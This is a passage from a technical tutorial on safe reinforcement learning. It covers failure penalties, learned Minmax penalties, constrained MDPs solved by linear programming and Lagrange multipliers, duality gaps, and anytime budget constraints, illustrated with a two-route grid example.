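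The formula therefore gives a sufficient penalty, but not always the smallest one. It is exact in some environments, such as the chain with *p* = 0, so no general formula based on the same quantities could always give a smaller number. In a workshop poster also called *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) drop the exact formula and redefine the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. They give a lower and an upper bound for it. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do so efficiently in every case. Even the frozen lake, where the agent can act in 11 cells and has four actions in each, has more than four million deterministic policies.

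For the taxi with a fuel tank, the formula is very conservative. Under the published reward function, an action loses between 0 and 29 points. If a run can last up to the default limit of 100 steps, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 29 × 100 = 2,900 for an empty tank, and more if *C* is below 1. A penalty of 325 to 400 points could be enough, according to the estimate in the previous section.

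### Sufficient penalties in other settings

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for discounted tasks with deterministic dynamics. If the agent starts where it can avoid failure forever, some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes the optimal policy the best of all safe policies. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty often cannot be computed.

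For agents with a battery, the decisive mistake may come long before the failure. A robot that has driven too far from its charger will run out whatever it does next, even if it has charge for many more moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) covers such delays. After a failure, the agent loses *K* points at every step forever. If failure follows at most *H* steps after it has become inevitable, the agent avoids the mistake when

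*K* > (R_max − R_min)/γᴴ − R_max.

The right-hand side comes from comparing the best case after the mistake with the worst case without it. After the mistake, the agent earns at most R_max for *H* steps and then loses *K* per step, while a safe agent earns at least R_min forever. With rewards from −0.5 to 9.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, *K* must exceed 1.6 when *H* is 10 and 17.8 when *H* is 100. Discounting reduces the weight of later failures, so a robot with a larger battery needs a larger penalty.

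Entropy-regularised training methods prevent the agent from becoming completely safe, because they reward it for keeping its choices random, so every action retains some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the result of Massiani and colleagues to these methods, but with a weaker guarantee for large penalties, called δ-safety. Suppose an agent in the two-route example chooses each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. With *F* = 60, the returns are 1 for the short route and 5 for the long one, so the agent takes the short route in 1.8% of runs. With *F* = 100 it does so in 0.03% of runs, and no finite penalty reduces this to zero.

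### Learning the penalty during training

Since *C* and *D* are hard to compute, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty while it learns the task. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. All four numbers start at 0, and the value range always includes the reward range. After each step, the agent:

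1. updates these four numbers
2. sets the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest value, or to the lowest reward if that is lower
3. replaces the reward it just received with this penalty if it has entered an unsafe state
4. updates its policy and value estimates as usual.

The method treats *D* × R_min as the lowest possible value and *D* × R_max as the highest, so the formula becomes their difference divided by *C*. It then sets *C* to 1, which is correct only in a deterministic environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that in a random environment the penalty will still grow, because each accident lowers the value estimates.

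This growth can stop too early. Once the agent in the two-route example has reached the goal, the highest value is 9.5 and the lowest is −0.5, so the penalty is 10. With that penalty, the short route is worth 6.05 and the long route 5. No state on either route has a negative value that could raise the penalty further. Unless the agent has a very unlikely series of falls early in training, the penalty stays near 10, about half of what is needed, and the agent keeps falling in one run out of ten.

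Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates as the penalty. They support it with continuous-control experiments and point out that it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### Experiments with the learned penalty

In their first 2023 experiment, Nangue Tasse and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents on a small grid with a goal, a wall and one lava cell next to the start. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step. A random action replaces the agent's chosen action with a given slip probability. They trained the agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

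One experiment compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 with the learned penalty at a slip probability of 0.25. Agents trained with small penalties ended their runs early in the lava, and large penalties made training take longer. The learned penalty gave a low failure rate without the longest training times. A second experiment compared slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The learned penalties ranged from about 1.25 to 2.75 and increased with the slip probability. Failures also increased, which is unavoidable when an agent that often slips starts beside lava. Judging whether the learned penalty was large enough therefore requires comparing the failure rate with the lowest rate that any policy could achieve.

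The main comparison uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot has to reach a series of goals on a plane without touching hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the task harder by ending the episode with a reward of −1 at the first collision. They compared four methods over 10 runs each:

- trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm without a safety constraint
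- TRPO with the learned penalty
- TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that training adjusts
- constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost at each update.

The last two are constrained methods (see "Limits on expected cost"), both with a cost limit of zero. The learned penalty reduced the failure rate far below that of the other three methods, which reached similar returns by taking short, risky paths. Its returns were lower, partly because the task also rewards every movement towards the goal.

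The experiment is good evidence that a penalty of −1 was too small and that these two constrained methods did not meet their limit. It is weaker evidence for the learned penalty, because it includes no agent with a larger fixed penalty, such as 10. An additional comparison with a cost limit of 25 provides little evidence about constraints in this task, because an episode ends at the first collision and its cost cannot come near 25.

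In a simpler task with one large hazard, slip probabilities of up to 0.5 made little difference to the failure rate or the return. But the learned penalty did less well in the original Safety Gym task, where the robot can touch a hazard and continue. The robot touched fewer hazards than with the other methods, but it struggled to collect rewards. The theory applies only to unsafe states that end the run, so it does not cover this task, or a drone that loses a little charge each time it enters strong wind.

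Another limitation that Nangue Tasse and colleagues name is that every unsafe state counts as equally bad. Suppose the battery in the two-route example holds 5 units, and both the hole and an empty battery count as unsafe. An equal penalty for both makes the agent take the short route, because the long route is certain to end in failure. This prevents the mistake described in the previous section, where a large failure penalty led the agent to strand itself. But a designer who considers a stranded robot much less serious than a broken one cannot express this with equal penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest giving less serious failures a fraction of the Minmax penalty. The guarantee no longer applies if that fraction is below the bound, which it may be.

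### The price of large penalties

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. A very large penalty would also suffice in theory, but they warn that in practice it can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

One reason is that rare, large penalties make small differences between returns hard to detect. Suppose the agent compares two routes of 10 and 11 moves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall at the end. The shorter route is better by 0.5 points. With *F* = 20, the agent needs about 4 runs on a route to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.5. With *F* = 1,000, it needs about 4,000. With a large penalty, the agent quickly learns to avoid a route with a 10% risk, but it takes much longer to choose between two nearly safe routes.

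Large penalties also discourage exploration. When *F* is 1,000, an agent that has only discovered the short route expects a return of −93. If it could stand still without losing reward, it would do so, and it might never find the optimal policy, which is to take the long route safely to the goal for a return of 5.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in a grid world where an agent must cross an island without entering the water. The agent trained on four versions of the map, using Q-learning with a neural network. Entering the water ended the run with a penalty, and only the goal gave a reward. After early failures, the network assigned low values to all cells, even those far from water. The agent then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the run reached its 100-step limit.

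A second agent also received the distance to the nearest water as part of its state. It learned to give low values only to the risky cells, explored more of the island and found the optimal policy. Both agents had the same penalty, so its size alone does not explain the over-caution of the first agent, which could not tell which cells were risky. For tasks where the distance to danger is unknown, Mani and colleagues train a second network to predict how many steps remain before the agent enters an unsafe state.

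*RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case, in which the agent is penalized for failures but gets no reward for finishing the task. Task success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. The paper calls this the "inaction trap" and recommends keeping the reward for the outcome as the main signal.

Penalties on the amount by which expected cost exceeds a limit have similar problems. According to *CSPO* (2026), large penalty coefficients can make training updates noisier and the agent too conservative.

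A penalty that is large enough for safety and small enough for training may not exist for a given algorithm. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) trained controllers with different weights on a penalty for violating constraints. Without a penalty, the controller violated them 82.8% of the time. The best weight, 0.1, reduced this only to 67.0%, and training did not converge with weights above 1.

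## Limits on expected cost

An MDP with limits on expected costs is called a constrained MDP. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, which allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is called feasible, and the agent has to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

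In the two-route example, suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so that the expected cost is the probability of a fall. The limit is 0.05, the move cost is 0.5 and there is no failure penalty. Always taking the short route returns 7 but exceeds the limit, so the best deterministic policy that complies is to take the long route, which returns 5. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start of every run to choose its route does better, falling with probability 0.05 and returning 6 on average.

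### Linear programming over frequencies

*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that the Bellman equation does not hold for constrained problems, so an algorithm cannot find the best policy by working backwards from the end of a run. The right action in one state depends on how much of the allowance the agent uses elsewhere. Suppose half of all runs started one move from the goal, out of danger. An agent that always took the short route from the usual start would then fall in only 5% of runs, so it would no longer need the coin. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example of the same effect. Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained one may have no policy that is best wherever the run starts.

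The standard solution is to stop calculating values and to calculate frequencies. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The expected return is the sum of x(s,a) times the reward for that action, and the expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Both are linear in x. The frequencies must also be consistent, which means that the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives there:

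Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in *s*. Maximising a linear function under linear conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Under the resulting policy, the agent in state *s* takes action *a* with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state.

In the two-route example, every move on a route has the same frequency as the first one, so three unknowns are enough: *S* for the short route, *L* for the long route and *H* for the adjacent hole. The program is to maximise

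7*S* + 5*L* − 0.5*H*

subject to *S* + *L* + *H* = 1 and 0.1*S* + *H* ≤ 0.05, with no negative frequencies. The adjacent hole uses up the allowance and lowers the return, so *H* is 0. The limit then allows *S* to be at most 0.5, and the best return is 6.

*Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) uses linear programs for agents with limited resources. It notes that the usual algorithms for MDPs are surprisingly hard to extend to constraints without making the state or action space much larger. A linear program avoids this, but it requires the transition probabilities and one unknown for every pair of state and action. For the taxi with a fuel tank, the program has about 51,000 unknowns, which is manageable, but a robot that acts on camera images has far too many states for this method.

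### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the two-route example, the deterministic policies have fall probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 1, none of which equals the limit of 0.05. Randomised policies can achieve the probabilities in between, including 0.05.

An optimal policy needs only a small amount of randomness. With *K* limits on long-run average costs, an agent never needs to randomise in more than *K* states, according to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. For discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with *M* constraints, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a deterministic one. In the two-route example, which has one constraint, the agent randomises only at the start.

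The agent can also draw a complete deterministic policy once and follow it from then on. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages, one such draw is enough, and the set it is drawn from needs at most one more policy than there are binding constraints. The expected cost is the same, but the actual cost varies more. Over 100 runs, an agent that tosses a coin before each run falls 5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. An agent that tosses one coin for all 100 runs falls either about 10 times or never.

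Designers may not want random behaviour. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that randomness makes a system harder to reproduce, explain and hold to account, for example in autonomous driving. But the post also proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of finding a round trip through *N* cities that visits each city once. Leaving one chosen city earns a reward of 1, and two limits together force the discounted total to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy achieves this total only if it passes through all the other cities and returns to the chosen one every *N* steps.

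An agent can use memory instead of a coin flip. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, with one constraint on a long-run average, a round-robin policy without randomness is also optimal. The two-route agent could alternate between the routes from run to run.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A fixed failure penalty *F* cannot produce a fall rate of 5%, because the optimal policy switches from one route to the other at *F* = 20. At exactly 20, every mix of the two routes has the same expected reward, so the 50/50 mix that would give 5% is no better than any other.

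Lagrangian methods treat the penalty as an unknown. They combine the return and the cost into a single function,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − *d*),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a given λ, this is the return with a failure penalty of λ plus the constant λ*d*, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − *d*))

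The step size η controls how quickly the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose λ starts at 0.5, η is 20 and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ in every round. For the first 20 rounds it takes the short route. Its fall probability is 0.05 above the limit, so λ rises by 1 each round until it reaches 20.5. The agent then switches to the long route, λ drops back to 19.5, and the agent returns to the short route, alternating this way forever. The average fall probability is 0.06 over the first 100 rounds and 0.051 over the first 1,000. The average approaches the limit, but in every round the agent either takes twice the allowed risk or gives up a point of return unnecessarily.

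With a limit of 0, the same procedure works smoothly. The multiplier rises by 2 per round, passes 20 after ten rounds and stays there, and the agent keeps to the long route. A large enough fixed penalty would have worked just as well.

Researchers disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should change faster. Most convergence proofs update the multiplier more slowly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that this cannot work when the best policy is random, and simulates a problem with one state and two actions in which the agent should take each action half the time. When the multiplier was updated more slowly, it settled at its optimal value, but the policy kept jumping between the two actions. Updating the policy more slowly let the agent find the right mix, although the multiplier did not settle, and the post describes the oscillations and slow convergence as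 worrying for such a simple problem.

### Zero duality gap

Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves for a given λ. For a feasible policy, the term −λ(J_C − d) is zero or positive, so D(λ) is never lower than the best feasible return. The lowest value of D is the tightest upper bound this method provides. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible return.

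In the two-route example, D(λ) is 7 − 0.05λ up to λ = 20 and 5 + 0.05λ above it. Its lowest value is 6, at λ = 20. This equals the return of the fair coin, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that discounted problems with bounded rewards have no duality gap if they satisfy Slater's condition, which means that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The result is not obvious, because the return is a complicated function of the policy and most problems of this kind do have a gap. The proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is another policy with exactly those frequencies. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which is enough to close the gap.

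In the two-route example, the best return is 5 + 20*d* when the limit *d* is between 0 and 0.1, and stays at 7 for higher limits. The slope of 20 is also the best multiplier, so in this range each additional percentage point of allowed risk raises the best return by 0.2. If the agent may only use deterministic policies, the best return jumps from 5 to 7 at *d* = 0.1. It is then not a concave function of *d*, and the duality gap at *d* = 0.05 is 1.

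Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can approximate any policy. If the network's action probabilities are off by at most ε in every state, its normalised frequencies are off by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 per state can grow to 0.1. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that a gap can also appear when the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case. The gap there disappears once the probabilities are known exactly.

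A gap of zero guarantees that the best return is 6 and the best multiplier is 20, but it does not identify the optimal policy. At λ = 20, every mix of the two routes gives L the same value of 6, including the policy that always takes the short route and breaks the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays at random, so knowing the opponent's best strategy does not show that a player should randomise too, even though any other strategy can be exploited.

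### The monitoring problem

In the two-route example, a designer who sets the penalty too high still gets a safe agent and loses only one point. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which fixed weights do not produce a compliant policy. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the remaining time as possible in R₀.

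An agent that chooses between its two available actions with equal probability solves the task, because it spends exactly a third of its time in each place. Suppose the designer tries to obtain this behaviour with a weighted reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂:

| Weights | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to R₀ whenever it can, which leaves only half its time for R₁ and R₂ together |
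| At least one above 1 | Settles in a region with the largest weight and stays there |
| One equal to 1, the other below 1 | Avoids the region with the lower weight |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything, because every policy earns the same reward |

The only weights that allow the required behaviour also allow every other behaviour. A better-designed reward for the same states and actions would not help, because some deterministic policy would always be optimal for it. A deterministic agent that sees only its current place always leaves R₀ in the same direction.

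An agent with memory could solve the task without randomness, for instance by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide such a memory by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent sees many values of λ₁ and λ₂ and learns the best policy for each combination, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After training, the agent keeps updating the multipliers as it acts. λ₁ rises when the agent has recently spent less than a third of its time in R₁ and falls when it has spent more, so each multiplier tracks how far the agent is behind its target for that region. When λ₁ becomes the largest weight and exceeds 1, the agent stays in R₁ until it has caught up.

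In a simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multipliers changed every ten steps. The agent switched between always leaving R₁ and always staying there, so it never followed the optimal policy, but it spent an average of one third of its time in R₁. The researchers prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the loss of return is at most proportional to the step size. They also tested a continuous version, in which the agent had to monitor four regions of a square area for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

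A limit on expected cost suits tasks in which the agent can make up for a shortfall, as when a patrol robot that neglects a region in the morning returns in the afternoon. But a robot that falls into a hole today cannot undo the damage by taking the long route tomorrow.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a multiplier between episodes after training. It caps the multiplier at the largest tested value that keeps the average return above 75% of the return without a penalty. The cap was lowest in DarkRoom, at 1, and was 30 in two simulated robot tasks, so a suitable range for one task is a poor guide to the range for another. On average, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap and then declined slowly.

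### Enforcing limits on neural networks

When a neural network represents the policy, the algorithm has to estimate expected costs from sampled runs. Constrained policy optimisation, the method of Achiam and colleagues, builds the limit into every update. It selects the policy with the highest estimated return among those that stay close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. The new policy must stay close because the estimates come from runs of the current one. After an update, the true expected cost is at most

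*d* + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest permitted average change in the policy, measured as a KL divergence. The quantity ε is the largest effect, in any state, of the new policy's choice of action on the expected future cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is about 1,400ε. The bound is therefore only tight for very small updates, which would make training slow. In the Safety Gym experiment in the previous section, constrained policy optimisation did not meet its limit.

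Most alternatives adjust a multiplier, which requires only a small change to a standard algorithm, but the cost tends to oscillate around the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation using control theory. The standard update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, so the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the size of the current violation and another for how quickly the cost is changing. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the standard update made the cost oscillate throughout training, and the added terms damped this.

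*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the agent's unpredictable response to the multiplier and compensates for it. The standard update and the method of Stooke and colleagues have the same form as special cases of this controller. The paper's experiments are all in simulation.

The benefit of a better controller is uncertain. *Saute RL* (2022) compared the method of Stooke and colleagues with an ordinary multiplier on several tasks and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning.

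### A grid with random pits

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, tested a method without a multiplier on a 12 by 12 grid. Each cell is a pit with probability 0.3. The agent starts in a corner and has to reach a goal on the opposite side within 200 steps. It earns 1,000 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Passing through a pit has a cost of 10 but does not end the run. The limit on the expected total cost is 20, which allows at most two pits per run on average. With probability 0.05, a random action replaces the one the agent chose.

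Their method turns the limit for the whole run into a limit for each state. An ordinary value function estimates the cost still to come, and a backward value function estimates the average cost the agent incurs on its way to the current state. Both include the cost of the current cell, so it is subtracted once from their sum. The agent may take an action only if the result is at most 20. Suppose the agent reaches a safe cell with an average cost of 12 so far. If the direct route from there has an expected cost of 10, the total is 22 and the agent rules it out. It can still take a detour with an expected cost of 4.

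Satija and colleagues compared this method with an unconstrained agent and a Lyapunov method. The Lyapunov method also sets limits for individual states, but its exact form must solve a linear program at every update. Over 20 random seeds, the agent with backward value functions kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov agent but earned a somewhat lower return. Some loss of return is expected because the limits for individual states are stricter than the original limit.

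Both constrained agents exceeded the limit early in training. Satija and colleagues prove that a feasible policy remains feasible if each update is small enough, but their agents started with a random, infeasible policy. Until an agent has learned where the pits are, it cannot reliably avoid them. The experiment also did not include a multiplier method, so a designer cannot use it to choose between the two approaches.

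The backward value function has a more basic limitation. An agent that has passed through two pits has used its whole allowance, but in the cell above it still acts as if its cost so far were 12, so it takes the same risks as an agent that has passed through fewer pits.

### Convergence and violations during learning

Recent theoretical work aims to prevent the endless alternation between policies. For standard multiplier methods, most guarantees cover only a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the designer must then store every policy and draw one at random for deployment, so the cost limit holds only on average over the draw. In the two-route example, about half of the stored policies always take the short route.

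Lu and colleagues instead use entropy regularisation, the reward for random choices mentioned in the previous section. The best policy then changes gradually with the multiplier. The table compares the probability of a fall in the two-route example with and without such a reward, using a weight of 1 on the entropy:

| Multiplier | Without entropy reward | With entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7.3% |
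| 19 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 20 | Anything from 0 to 10% | 5% |
| 21 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 30 | 0 | 2.7% |

With the entropy reward, the multiplier settles at 20 and the agent takes each route half the time. For a limit of 0.02, the multiplier would settle at about 34 and the agent would take the short route in a fifth of runs. The entropy reward also makes the agent act at random where randomness doesn't help, so its weight must be small for an accurate result.

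The method of Lu and colleagues converges to a single policy. The number of policy updates it needs to come within ε of the best return and of the limits grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. For an earlier method for tasks of fixed length, the number grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. Lu and colleagues also do not need the assumption, used in many other earlier results, that a run can start in any state. This assumption is false in the two-route example. Their proofs cover small MDPs and policies based on linear features, but not deep neural networks.

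An agent that ends up with a good policy may still have caused many accidents during training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that guarantees of safety during learning and guarantees for the deployed policy are not interchangeable. Even within the learning phase, the result depends on whether rounds below the risk limit can offset rounds above it. For the alternating agent in the two-route example, the two largely cancel out, and the net excess over the limit is 1 after both 100 and 1,000 rounds. If only the rounds above the limit count, the total excess is 3 after 100 rounds and 25.5 after 1,000, and it continues to grow.

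Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, use the stricter count of violations, in which safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones, because a safe day does not reverse an injury. Their algorithm starts with a tighter limit than the designer's and relaxes it as the agent learns about the environment. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, and the policy itself converges. This caution reduces return. Over *T* episodes, the total shortfall in return grows as *T* to the power of 5/6, compared with the square root of *T* for two methods from 2025 whose guarantees apply only to an average of their policies. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the shortfalls would be 100,000 and 1,000. Zuo and colleagues confirmed the low violations in experiments on small MDPs.

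### Averages and single runs

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over runs, and individual runs can be far above it. *Saute RL* reports the distribution of safety costs for Car Goal, a simulated driving task, during training:

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
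| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier of Stooke and colleagues | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |

With constrained policy optimisation, one run in ten had a cost of at least 53, more than three times the mean. The multiplier of Stooke and colleagues had the lowest mean cost of the four methods, but the highest cost in the worst 1% of runs.

The difference matters most for resources, because an agent cannot use battery charge left over from another run. Suppose the battery in the two-route example holds 7 units, and the designer limits the expected consumption to 7. The fair coin meets this limit exactly, since the short route uses 4 units and the long route 10. But on the long route, the battery runs out three moves before the goal. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the limit to every run (see "Budgets that no run may exceed").

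## Budgets that no run may exceed

A battery of 8 units with no charger is too small for the fair-coin policy from the previous section, even though the policy uses 7 units on average. The policy meets a limit of 8 on expected consumption and the limit of 0.05 on the probability of a fall, but the battery runs out two moves short of the goal on every run that takes the long route. Each of these runs returns −4, which lowers the policy's average return from 6 to 1.5.

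Measuring consumption would not reveal the problem, because a dead battery ends the run. No run uses more than 8 units, so even an agent that always takes the long route meets the limit on expected consumption.

### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a limit that applies to every run. If c₁, c₂, … are the costs of the steps, *B* is the budget and *H* is the number of steps, a policy meets the anytime constraint when

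P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ *B* for every *k* from 1 to *H*) = 1.

The running total must stay within the budget at every step of every possible run, however unlikely. If the budget is 8 and each move uses 1, the short route complies and the long route does not. The best policy is to always take the short route, which returns 7 and ends in the hole in 10% of runs. If the designer also requires that no run ends in a hole, no route is allowed, a conflict that was not visible when the two limits applied to averages.

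If some steps lower the running total, a run can exceed its budget partway through and still finish within it. McMahan and Zhu treat refuelling as a negative cost. If a car with a 10-unit tank used 12 units and then took on 5, its final total would be 7, but it would have run out of fuel on the way. A plain sum also lets the agent store more fuel than the tank holds (see "Agents that can recharge"). *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) uses "anytime" in a different sense, to describe a learning algorithm that returns a safe policy whenever someone stops it.

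Under an anytime constraint, a tiny change in the budget can change the best return drastically. With 4 units of battery, the agent can finish the short route for a return of 7, the best available. With 3.9 units, the only route within the budget leads into the adjacent hole and returns −0.5. If the limit of 3.9 applied to expected consumption instead, the best return would fall only to 6.75, because the agent could take the short route in 29 of every 30 runs and enter the adjacent hole in the other. McMahan and Zhu note that these jumps rule out standard methods such as linear programming.

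### Why the agent has to remember its spending

A taxi needs its fuel level in the state because the level affects what happens next. An agent with a budget may need to remember its past spending even when that spending doesn't affect the environment. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a two-step task. Suppose the budget is 8 units. The first step uses either 8 units or none, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent can use 8 units to earn 10 points, or do nothing and use none.

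An agent that remembers the first cost takes the points only if that cost was 0, so it earns 5 on average and never exceeds the budget. An agent without this memory cannot tell whether the first cost was 0. If it ever takes the points, some runs cost 16, which exceeds the budget, so it has to do nothing and earns 0.

A limit on expected cost fails here too. An agent that takes the points half the time has an expected cost of exactly 8, but one run in four costs 16. The designer could lower the limit until no run exceeds the budget, but it would have to drop to 4, and the agent would again earn nothing.

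### Turning the budget into an ordinary MDP

McMahan and Zhu show that the total spent so far is all the agent needs to remember. They convert the problem into an ordinary MDP as follows:

1. Replace each state with a pair that consists of the state and the total cost so far, beginning with the start state and 0.
2. In each pair, remove every action that could push the total above the budget. Add the pairs to which the remaining actions can lead, and repeat.
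3. Solve the resulting MDP with the original rewards, using any planning or learning algorithm.
4. During a run, keep a tally of the costs and look up the action for the current pair.

In the two-route example with a battery of 8, the agent on the long route reaches the eighth cell with a total of 8. The ninth move would raise the total to 9, so step 2 removes it. No action remains, and the pair gets a value of minus infinity. The Bellman equation carries this value back to the start, so the agent takes the short route.

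If the agent could stand still without using energy, it would still have one allowed action in the eighth cell, and the long route would stay within the budget. The agent would then stop in that cell with an empty battery. A budget therefore does not make an agent finish its task, so the reward still has to do that.

Step 2 removes an action even if the chance of overspending is tiny. Suppose wind makes each move use 2 units instead of 1 with probability 0.1. The short route then needs 8 units in the worst case, so with a battery of 7 it exceeds the budget in one run in 10,000. Step 2 therefore rules it out, and the only route left leads into the adjacent hole. Few designers would want this, so a limit on the probability of overspending may be more sensible for rare events.

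An anytime constraint never requires random behaviour, though a limit on expected cost can. If a random policy stays within budget in every run, each action it might take does too, so the agent can always choose the best of them.

An agent can also apply what it learns at one battery level to others. For budgets that count damage, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) proves that an action that is safe with *k* units left is also safe with more. The agent therefore needs only one threshold for each state and action, the smallest budget at which the action is safe. This might be 4 units for setting off on the short route and 10 for the long one.

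### When the problem is hard

The new MDP can be much larger than the original, because each state appears once for every total cost with which the agent can reach it. This is not a problem if all costs are whole units. A budget of 8 allows only nine totals, and the state of the taxi with a fuel tank already includes its fuel level. But if every step has a different fractional cost, the number of totals can double with each step.

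McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. At each step, the agent either leaves the next item or takes it, which earns the item's value and uses up budget equal to its weight. The best policy within the budget is therefore the best way to pack the knapsack. In their experiments on such problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. At the growth rate they give, 25 steps would take about three years.

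With two budgets, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard. Suppose a delivery robot has four stretches to cover, of lengths 3, 5, 6 and 8. Driving a stretch fast uses extra fuel equal to its length, and driving it slowly uses the same amount of spare time. The robot has 11 units of each, so it must split the stretches into two groups of equal total length, here 3 + 8 and 5 + 6, and drive one group fast and the other slowly. The number of possible combinations grows from 16 with four stretches to about a trillion with 40. Any efficient method that guarantees a nearly optimal policy in every such problem could also solve this splitting problem efficiently.

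An agent with a fuel limit and a time limit can still be tractable. Adding a step counter from 0 to 100 to the taxi would increase its 8,576 states to at most about 866,000, which a computer can handle. The problem becomes hard when costs are finely graded or there are many budgets.

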